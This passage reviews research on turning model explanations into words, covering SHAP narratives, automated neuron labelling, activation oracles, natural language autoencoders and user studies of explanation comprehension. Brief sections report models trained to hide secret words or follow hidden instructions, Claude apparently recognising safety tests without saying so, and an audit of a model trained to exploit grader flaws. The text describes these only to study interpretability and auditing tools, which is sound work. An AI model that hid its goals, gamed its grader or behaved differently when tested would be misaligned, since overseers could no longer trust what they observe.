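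Many of the remaining failures were mistakes by the evaluator. When a narrative described one effect as "slight" and another as "minor", the language models gave different answers about which was larger. A human reader might well have the same difficulty. Some successful revisions made the ranking clear by calling a feature "the second most impactful factor".

He and Martens also had five language models vote on the content of each narrative. This reduced the failures from 3 to 1 in the best combination, but made most of the DeepSeek-based systems less accurate, because weaker models could outvote a correct reading. Longer narratives were also harder to correct. GPT-5's final rank accuracy was 82.9% with eight features, compared with 96.8% with four.

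### NEURON and the judgement of quality

Another remedy is to give the translator more background knowledge. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether patients in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Its language model receives the SHAP values, notes about the patient, entries from a standard dictionary of medical concepts, and a table of clinical thresholds, such as the oxygen level that counts as dangerously low. Ordinary code writes the list of features with their values and effects, so the language model has fewer facts to get wrong.

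Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated 30 narratives from one fixed set of patient data. The features mentioned in the narratives carried 94.2% of the weight of the top SHAP values. A stricter measure required the right name, value and direction for each feature, and the narratives met it for 71.8% of items. Measuring only whether features are mentioned therefore overstates how much of the raw explanation the narratives conveyed correctly.

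They also compared the narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP values on four measures that they call "human-aligned". The narratives scored 0.807 on average and the SHAP text 0.558. A language model gave these scores, and an assessment by clinicians is still to come.

| Measure | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
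| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The narratives scored higher mainly because the judge rated them as more useful and easier to understand, and almost none of the improvement was in faithfulness. The SHAP text came straight from the attributions but scored only 0.753 for faithfulness, which raises doubts about how well the judge measured faithfulness.

The additional sources create another problem because the narrative can draw on the patient's notes, which the predictive model did not read. If the narrative mentions a symptom that appears only in the notes, a doctor may think that the symptom influenced the prediction. The prompt separates the sources into sections, but its last section combines them into a general interpretation, which can be medically sound without being a faithful account of the prediction.

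Background knowledge did not stop models from inventing details either. A small language model sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed neither. A larger model was more reliable, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that it could also add outside information.

### Templates, rewording and a model's own reasons

The pipelines so far use language models partly because these models write fluently. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether fluent wording makes an explanation more informative. They studied three small language models that answer questions about a passage of text, and used GPT-5 mini, rather than a person, as the predictor. The predictor saw the passage, one question and the small model's answer, then had to predict that model's answer to a different question about the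 same passage, once without an explanation and once with one.

Some explanations came from attributions. Software altered parts of the passage, measured how much the answer changed, and identified the most influential sentence or word. It then reported the result using a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o mini reworded the selected features as one concise sentence, with instructions to add nothing.

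The remaining explanations were the models' own rationales, either justifications given after the answer or step-by-step reasoning given before it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers the predictor got exactly right, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
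| Template with the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attributions reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Template with the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The stiff template with a whole sentence was several times more useful than the fluent rewording, possibly because the template quotes the passage exactly, while a concise paraphrase can lose details the predictor needs. The amount of text also mattered, since a single influential word was almost useless. A designer who wants users to anticipate a model's answers might therefore do better to show the selected evidence and reword it as little as possible.

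Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gains, but much of its value came from information about the passage. When the predictor used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama 3's own answers. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This fact helps predict how any careful reader would answer a question about the Eastern office, but it reveals little about how a particular model works.

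## Describing the internals of large language models in words, 2023–2026

The templates in Hong and Roth's test showed which words in a passage most affected a model's answer, but not what the model did with them. Other researchers look for that inside the network, also in two stages. They first find a part that matters, then label it with a name or sentence that people can read. Raytheon BBN had labelled neurons in an image classifier this way. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the labels.

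An activation is a number that a unit of the network, such as a neuron, produces for a given token of text. The word can also mean the whole list of numbers a layer produces. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection.

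### How automatic labelling works

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Their method has four steps:

1. Software runs GPT-2 on a large amount of text and records the neuron's activation on each token.
2. GPT-4 reads some snippets of this text with the activations written beside the tokens, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
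3. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads the description and some snippets without activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
4. Ordinary code calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the label's score, and 1 is perfect.

The score resembles DARPA's test of a user's mental model, with a language model in place of the user. A good label should let a reader who has never seen the neuron predict its behaviour.

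OpenAI reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people.

### A high score for an incomplete label

Suppose a neuron activates strongly on words for rain and weakly on other words about wet weather. If GPT-4 gets only the strongest examples, it might write "words for rain". The simulator then predicts 10 for those words and 0 for everything else.

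| Word | Real activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 10 | 10 |
| drizzle | 9 | 10 |
| downpour | 10 | 10 |
| umbrella | 3 | 0 |
| puddle | 2 | 0 |
| damp | 3 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 |
| seven | 0 | 0 |
| because | 0 | 0 |

If the test contains only the three rain words and the three unrelated words at the bottom, the label scores 0.998. Adding the three weak words lowers the score only to 0.96, because large values dominate a correlation. But the label still misses half of the words that activate the neuron. If people write about umbrellas more often than downpours, it misses more than half of the times the neuron is active.

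### Whether the labels hold up

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels they counted with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list matching words and phrases, then put these into sentences and recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large collection of text for anything that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered it.

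The neurons activated on 64% of the text that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, higher-scoring labels did no better (correlation −0.1).

The scores were misleading partly because each came from only ten snippets, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Only a random snippet containing "2001" would reveal the error. If one snippet in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random snippets does is about 0.5%.

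Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 used the neurons for what the labels described. For example, GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about another year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons had such effects. OpenAI had acknowledged that its labels described only what activates a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next, or it might count sentences.

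Labelling has since become much cheaper. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Some tests now also cover weak activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate group for those that do not activate it. A language model writes the label from examples of every group, then uses the label to guess which groups 50 documents came from. The score is a rank correlation, which stops the strongest activations from dominating. With three groups (strong, weak and none), the rain label would score 0.87 instead of 0.96.

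A label can score better without identifying a single feature or describing something the model learned. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines labels that fit many features. It cites a paper's finding that automated scores do not distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights. Models with random weights have learned nothing, so their good scores must come from patterns in the text.

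In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design, goals and experimental conditions make it hard to conclude how well sparse autoencoders work.

### Circuit diagrams with named parts

Researchers draw attribution graphs to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a label for one feature does not do. The nodes in a graph are input tokens, features or neurons, and possible next tokens. Each connection has a weight that estimates how much one node affected another. A graph for a single prompt can contain hundreds of features, so researchers sort similar ones into groups, called supernodes, and name each group.

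The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the diagram, a group named "Dallas" leads to one named "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "say Austin". The connections are calculated, but a researcher usually chooses the groups and names after reading snippets that activate each feature. Someone who sees only the diagram can't tell how much the researcher's judgement shaped it.

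Grouping and naming the features in an attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). They used GPT-5 mini instead, which labels each feature from five text snippets and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the labels into groups. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

Two tests compared GPT-5 mini's groups of features with groups that people had made in 15 graphs. In the first, a language model read a description of each group and tried to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups and 66.6% for the human ones. In the second, it had to identify the text that activated a group, and the results were almost equal, at 81.7% and 81.8%. The second test is probably fairer, because GPT-5 mini had formed its groups from the same kind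 of feature labels that the first test used. A language model wrote the descriptions for both sets of groups, so neither test compared the names that people had chosen.

The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the answer more likely. These labels therefore passed the kind of causal test that the neurons Huang and colleagues tested had failed. But in arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found. All the experiments used one small model, Gemma 2 2B.

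Because labelling takes little effort, researchers can also search for behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model choose the ten most interesting, and reported two of them. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text did not mention water, and when the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have been planning the river's name.

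*Circuit-Diff* (2026) warns that grouping features by their labels carries over any errors in the labels. Two other methods group features by their measured behaviour. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, run the model on a set of related prompts and group the features that activate on the same prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, calculate which earlier tokens caused each neuron to activate and which answers the neuron made more or less likely.

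ADAG then uses language models to label the groups and to score the labels by simulation. For eight groups from the capitals task, its labels predicted the causes of activation about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779) and predicted the effects better (0.812 versus 0.648). For the "say Austin" group, however, the human label predicted the causes much better (0.665 versus 0.437). ADAG normally writes several labels and keeps the best-scoring one, which probably helped its results.

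### Asking a model about another model's activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It is usually a copy of that model with extra training. Instead of reading general labels, the user can ask a question about a particular moment, such as what the model is about to do.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

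To use the oracle, a researcher runs the target model on a prompt and records an activation $v$, which is a list of numbers. The question to the oracle contains a placeholder token, and software changes the oracle's own activation $h$ at that token to

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the length of the list when treated as an arrow in space. The formula adds the direction of $v$ but rescales it to the length of $h$. The oracle therefore receives the pattern of the activation but not its overall strength.

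Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. This is a good test because an oracle can't simply read the word in the text. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that looks inside the model. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier technique 52%. The earlier techniques needed a separate procedure for each task, while the oracle needed only a question.

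### Answers from the text or from the oracle's own knowledge

An oracle can answer many other questions correctly without revealing anything about the target model. Suppose the target processes a sentence about the United States, and a researcher asks the oracle which currency the activations refer to. The oracle might decode "dollar" from the activations. But it could also recover from them that the text mentioned the United States (researchers call this text inversion) and supply the currency from its own training. In that case, the answer would be right even if the target model contained no information about US currency.

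In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested that question in four ways, using two earlier methods for turning activations into words. One method trains the translator, as Karvonen and colleagues do, and the other does not.

First, an ordinary copy of the translator received the original text and no activations. With Llama 3, the copy answered 64% of factual questions correctly on average, the same as the trained translator that received activations. With Ministral, the copy scored 68% and the trained translator 61%.

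Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then used the reconstruction to answer the questions. When this model had the activations for every token, the results were close to the trained translator's on most tasks. The activations therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the text.

The third test used a target model that had been taught facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and a translator that had not. The target learned the facts, but both translation methods scored 0% on all six types of question.

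Finally, they taught the facts to the translator but not to the target. The translator still gave the invented facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question, when a faithful translator should have reported none of them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches may be due to chance, but chance does not explain why the translator answered at all.

Karvonen and colleagues built a version of the test with invented people. Their oracles for openly available models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore get some knowledge from the activations, though most of their answers are wrong.

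In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) kept the nearby text the same and changed the earlier text given to the target model. One version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. They found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning in both versions, and asked the oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and never identified what was missing.

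They also edited the earlier reasoning so that the target would reconsider for a different reason. Whenever the oracle correctly reported the new reason, it was repeating a keyword from just before the activations. In a separate test on Chinese models that censor political topics, the oracle sometimes revealed more of the censored facts without activations than with them.

The oracles did better on some tasks. When the researchers artificially pushed a model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader could see it in the text. On a small test of 15 multiple-choice questions about why a model was changing course, the oracle scored 66%, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few tokens.

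### Making oracles more reliable

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suggest that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. Some oracles answer "no" to almost everything, but assign a higher probability to "yes" when it is correct. On one test of whether a model was giving in to the user's opinion, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but ranking the cases by the probability of "yes" gave an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This only partly answers Jakkli and colleagues, who had already used AUC for their version of the task and got 0.60 at best.

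Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly by using questions that are hard to answer from the nearby text. The score on their new tests, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They say that oracles still often invent details, and that reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same insight.

Users need to know when to believe an oracle's answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested four oracles on secret words. The oracles were right in 17% to 65% of cases, and their stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.

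Repeating the question works better. Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed on it. Of the answers kept, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Torrielli and colleagues recommend having the oracle score each possible answer when the user can list them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes another precaution, asking two-option questions with the options in both orders and averaging the results.

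Checking whether explanations agree won't reveal a consistent blind spot. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that further training can leave an oracle unable to name a particular concept, even though other methods can still find it in the activations. The oracle is usually confident when this happens.

### Turning the description back into activations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that checks descriptions of activations during training. One language model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, without being asked a question about it. A second model, the reconstructor, is trained to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for how closely the recreated activation matches the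 original.

The researchers measured how well the reconstructed activation matched the original by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Since the reconstructor's only input is the text, a good match means the text carries information about the activation.

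A description can produce a close match and still be false. The two models could develop a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The match became only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the target model had read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, a 2026 forum post, gives Anthropic's figures for its Claude Opus 4.6 system. Claims about the theme of the text were correct 64% of the time, claims about names 28%, and claims about details 24%. Nobody can check claims about the model's own thinking against the text in this way.

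The post also describes an experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Anthropic's method starts by training on summaries that Claude writes, and the experimenters had Claude write false ones instead. The resulting system explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a system that started with normal summaries, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Even the normal system's share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during later training. Both systems usually quote the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction despite the false claims.

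Anthropic's researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses. They look for themes that recur over several tokens and then check them by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. In another case, Claude ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

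Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, Claude's own text never mentioned being tested. They also counted two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both of which were conversations about designing tests. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The rates are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly Claude believed anything.

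The most practical evidence comes from an audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The agent could find it without seeing the training data when it had the descriptions, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

The model that wrote the descriptions had started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the same information about the grading flaws. This helps an auditor who wants to discover what a model has learned. But a description that mentions the flaws does not prove that the audited model was using that information when its activations were recorded.

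## What readers conclude from translated explanations, 2020–2026

An auditor could easily have concluded more from those descriptions than they supported. Readers of much simpler explanations make the same mistake, even when every number they see is correct. Since 2020, several experiments have measured how often this happens, first among data scientists and then among people with no technical training.

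### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, the people most likely to read explanations well. They interviewed six about problems at work, then built those problems into a test for eleven others at a large technology company. The model used US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants explored it with SHAP, while others were given a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that fits one curve for each feature and adds up the results.

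The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average for the dataset, as badly written software might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38, which appeared as a clear spike in the charts. Only four of the eleven participants questioned it. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

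On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Most of the problems they noticed came from two fairly easy questions, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. The group had 44 chances to notice one of the four faults in the data itself, and did so 11 times. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants considered it ready to deploy. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all.

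People read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less effort, which supports Rudin's case for interpretable models. But some users of each tool were overconfident. The two groups were also looking at different models, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

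### Confidence that did not survive a test

People often believe they understand how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion.

Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default for each. Red or blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could view more loans, or invent a borrower and see the model's prediction. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, and rated it again after writing an explanation of how it worked, after answering eight questions about its predictions, and after seeing their results.

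The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, and another 107 completed the study online on their own. In the online group, the average rating rose from 4.33 without explanations to 4.75 with the shading, then fell to 3.64 after participants saw their results. In the supervised group, 63% ended with a lower rating than they had given after exploring the explanations, as did 72% of the online group.

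Both groups did poorly on the eight questions, with the supervised group averaging 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66. Guessing would average about 1.9 (6/5 + 2/3), because six questions asked for one of five ranges of risk and two asked which of three loans was the riskiest or safest.

A low score would probably reduce anyone's confidence, so the final drop is weak evidence of an illusion. Better evidence is that 48% of the supervised group lowered their rating after just trying to write down how the model worked. Only 25% of the online group did so, and they had spent less than half as long exploring the table. Everyone who took the test had seen the SHAP values, so the study does not show whether the shading improved people's predictions.

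The difficulty came partly from having to generalise, because each SHAP value described one loan but the questions were about how the model behaved on other loans. Some participants remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, and missed another feature that also affected those cases.

### Leaky explanations

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked more closely at how readers reach such conclusions. They trained a neural network to score applications for a higher credit card limit and explained each score in three ways. SHAP values measured each feature's importance. A counterfactual gave the smallest set of changes that would produce a different result. Response curves, also called individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, showed how the applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the others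 stayed the same.

None of these contains the answer to every question an applicant might ask:

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features affected this score most? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this value help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

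Nine people without training in machine learning examined the explanations one at a time and answered the same four questions about each. They usually interpreted the information in an explanation correctly. When an explanation didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed, and made an assumption that let them work one out.

For example, four of the nine used the SHAP values to decide whether increasing a feature's value would raise the score. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values, so the applicant should increase them. This would be bad advice for someone whose score was lowered by six recent credit applications.

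All nine took the steepness or shape of the response curves as a sign of importance. A simple model shows why this fails. If a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the usual SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value. Suppose each percentage point of on-time payments adds 2 to the score, and each year of credit history adds 0.5. An applicant pays on time 90% of the time, which is average, and has 30 years of history, compared with an average of 14. The payment record contributes 2 × (90 − 90) = 0, and the history contributes 0.5 × (30 − 14) = 8. The curve for payments is four times as steep, but payments did nothing to set this applicant's score apart from the average.

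Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, by analogy with leaky abstractions in software, which hide details that a programmer sometimes needs. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the reader's question as well as on the explanation. A response curve, for example, doesn't show that its slope measures sensitivity rather than contribution. This omission is harmless to a reader who wants to know what would happen if they paid on time more often, but it misleads one who wants to know what mattered most.

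The researchers then showed the same nine people all three explanations on one screen, which together contained every answer. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. One had concluded from a response curve that the number of loans had helped the applicant. When the counterfactual did not list that feature among the changes to make, the participant took this as further proof.

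A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation did not reliably help either. One participant still thought that the features in a counterfactual must be the most important, even after reading the feature importance scores. The chatbot had shown the right chart but had not said what was wrong with the earlier inference. The study's nine interviews show that people can reason this way, but not how common it is, and all participants used the tools in the same order.

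### The Explanation Navigator

Research on learning suggests that people give up a misconception more readily if a text states why it is wrong and also supplies the right answer. Xuan and colleagues applied this idea to their chatbot. When a user asks a question about the explanation on the screen, the new version goes through four steps:

1. A language model works out what the user wants to know.
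2. It checks whether the current explanation contains the answer, using notes that the developers wrote on each method's purpose, workings and limits.
3. If the answer is missing, the system tells the user why the explanation cannot supply it.
4. The system then presents an explanation that does contain the answer, and describes why it is suitable.

Ordinary code calculates the explanations, so the language model does not have to produce the numbers. Only the fourth step adds information about the credit model, by running another method on it.

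The researchers tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person studied either feature importance or response curves for two sample applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot that stopped after the third step, so it gave warnings about scope but no further explanations. The last group had the full system. Everyone with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each applicant.

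All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | With scope warnings | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
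| Response curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Response curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had only the explanation scored below the 60% they would have got by choosing "cannot tell" every time. Scores on the answerable questions also rose with the chatbots, so the chatbots did not simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often. For feature importance, scores on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with scope warnings and 80.4% with the full system. The two chatbots did not differ significantly here, which makes sense because they work the same way when the explanation already contains the answer.

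(Some of the published averages do not fit together. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the separate scores for feature importance imply overall results of 44.3% without a chatbot and 71.6% with the full system. The ranking of the three conditions would stay the same.)

The gain from the fourth step is surprising at first, since participants could not consult the extra explanations during the test and the correct response to most questions was still "cannot tell". Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a suitable explanation next to an unsuitable one makes the limits of the unsuitable one easier to grasp. But the researchers ruled out testing the extra explanation without the warning on the basis of the interviews, so it remains uncertain how much the warning contributes to the full system.

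Practice could also explain part of the improvement, because people with a chatbot took about 16 minutes to complete the study, while those without one took 10. Practice cannot explain the difference between the two chatbots, because their users took almost the same time.

Participants often needed such help. A language model sorted the questions they typed and classified more than three-quarters as being about something the on-screen explanation did not contain. Even with the full system, participants gave a definite, or at least wrong, answer to more than a third of the unanswerable test questions.

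Readers' opinions of the explanations did not reliably reflect what they had learned. The scope warnings for feature importance improved understanding, but readers who received them gave the explanation lower ratings for detail than readers without a chatbot did. The full system eliminated this drop in ratings. Neither version significantly changed how easy readers found the explanations.

### Adding background to a credit decision

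A more modest approach leaves the raw explanation unchanged and helps readers understand the words around it. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, tried this with a copy of an IBM credit demonstration in which a neural network refuses a loan to a customer named John. The original page lists the facts that counted against John, such as the time since his last credit inquiry, but does not define a credit inquiry.

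The new version turned such terms into links. Clicking one opened an overview that software had assembled from about 60 web pages, mostly on credit scores. The software sorted passages by the kind of question they answered, such as why, how or when. This follows the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that explaining means answering a question to make someone understand.

The researchers recruited 103 people online and kept the results of 97. Forty-eight used the original page and could search the web, and 49 used the version with links. The group with links gave more correct answers to seven questions (p = 0.036), but the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.07, so the evidence is fairly weak. People with the links were no more satisfied and found the explanations more cumbersome to use.

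The questions also limit what can be concluded from the improvement. They covered, for example, what an inquiry is, how an account becomes delinquent, and what problems the bank's technology is known to have. None was about how the network had weighed the facts about John. The links may have helped people understand the explanation's vocabulary, which a loan applicant needs, but they added no information about the decision.

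### One solution in four formats

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, the study of school mathematics problems described earlier, comes closer to testing presentation alone. In it, 125 undergraduates each checked ten worked solutions in one of four formats. They had to decide whether each solution was right and, if not, identify the faulty step. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A faulty solution might treat each tile as a foot wide and arrive at 200 square feet instead of 50.

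| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text in highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text and did not differ significantly from one another. Students also worked slightly faster with them, averaging 57.9 seconds per problem with the graph and 64.7 with plain text, but no difference in time between any two formats was significant.

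Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90% on the first measure, which is higher than any group scored. The second measure is more informative because the student had to find the mistake. The graph's advantage over plain text on that measure was about 19 percentage points.

The shape of the graph may not account for all of the benefit. The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity, and a layout that kept the problem in view. Students who used the graph rated all of these features highly. The experiment therefore shows that a redesigned page can help people check reasoning, but not which part of the redesign matters most.

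### Explaining a program that people can read

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) started with a complete raw explanation. Their software learned logic programs, which consist of explicit rules that a trained person can read. They asked whether language models could explain these programs well enough to teach people the strategy in them.

The strategy is a way of finding a fault in an electrical circuit. A good test splits the possible locations of the fault into two groups of nearly equal size. If a fraction $p$ of the locations falls in one group, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

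$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight possible locations, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides 1 bit of information, and a test that separates one location from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each participant's choice of test by the information it provided, adjusted so that the best available test always scored 1.

Two language models trained on computer code described the programs in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation. Language-model judges scored the explanations. Human experts then examined the highest-scoring ones and chose those without technical errors. This step mattered because some high-scoring explanations had ignored the circuit's structure.

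The trial included 144 people recruited online. Forty learned from practice problems alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests in 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The last two kinds showed whether people could transfer the strategy.

The explanations made no significant difference on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). A trial of this size could have missed small benefits, but it provided no evidence that a faithful explanation of a readable program was enough to teach its strategy.

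The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. In this group, those who read the experts' explanations chose better circuit tests than those who had only practised or had read the language models' explanations. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over practice. Ai and colleagues think the reason is length, since the experts gave just the central rule and the language models wrote more. This is plausible, but the subgroup analysis was exploratory, and one problem is a rough measure of ability.

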